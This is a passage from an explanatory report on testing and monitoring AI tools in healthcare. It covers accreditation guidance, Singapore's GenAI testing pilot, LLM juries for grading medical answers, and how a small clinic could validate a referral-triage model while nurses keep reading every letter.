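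Published guidance supports this order, though it includes little arithmetic. In *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025), the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, tell hospitals to ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the place of use. They also recommend checking tools more often the closer the tools are to care decisions, and having suppliers report updates that might call for an unplanned check. The document leaves the details to later playbooks.

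In early 2025, Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organizations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, and it made the scheme permanent that July, according to the OECD. The pilot examined whole applications rather than the models inside them (AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*). Its organizers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results (EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*), so testing is unlikely to become cheap soon.

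Language models can take over some of the grading. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), a jury of three models agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 against 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both figures measure agreement on the quality of written answers, and neither is high. A small organization could use such a jury to choose which traces its doctors read, as long as the doctors also read some that the jury passed.

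A clinic with 1,000 referrals a year would need three years to collect 300 urgent letters. It can pool letters with similar clinics, but it should still check a sample of its own letters because those clinics may serve different patients. The joint guidance advises organizations to use their existing quality and safety teams and to specify in the contract who does the monitoring.

The clinic can also limit the model to moving letters to the front of the queue, while a nurse still reads every letter within the usual time. A letter that the model overlooks then waits no longer than before, unless the promoted letters delay it. In the referral study that JUCM describes, a negative result likewise led to further human evaluation. This saves less labour, but the clinic can start with a few dozen local letters and a count of how often the nurses disagree.
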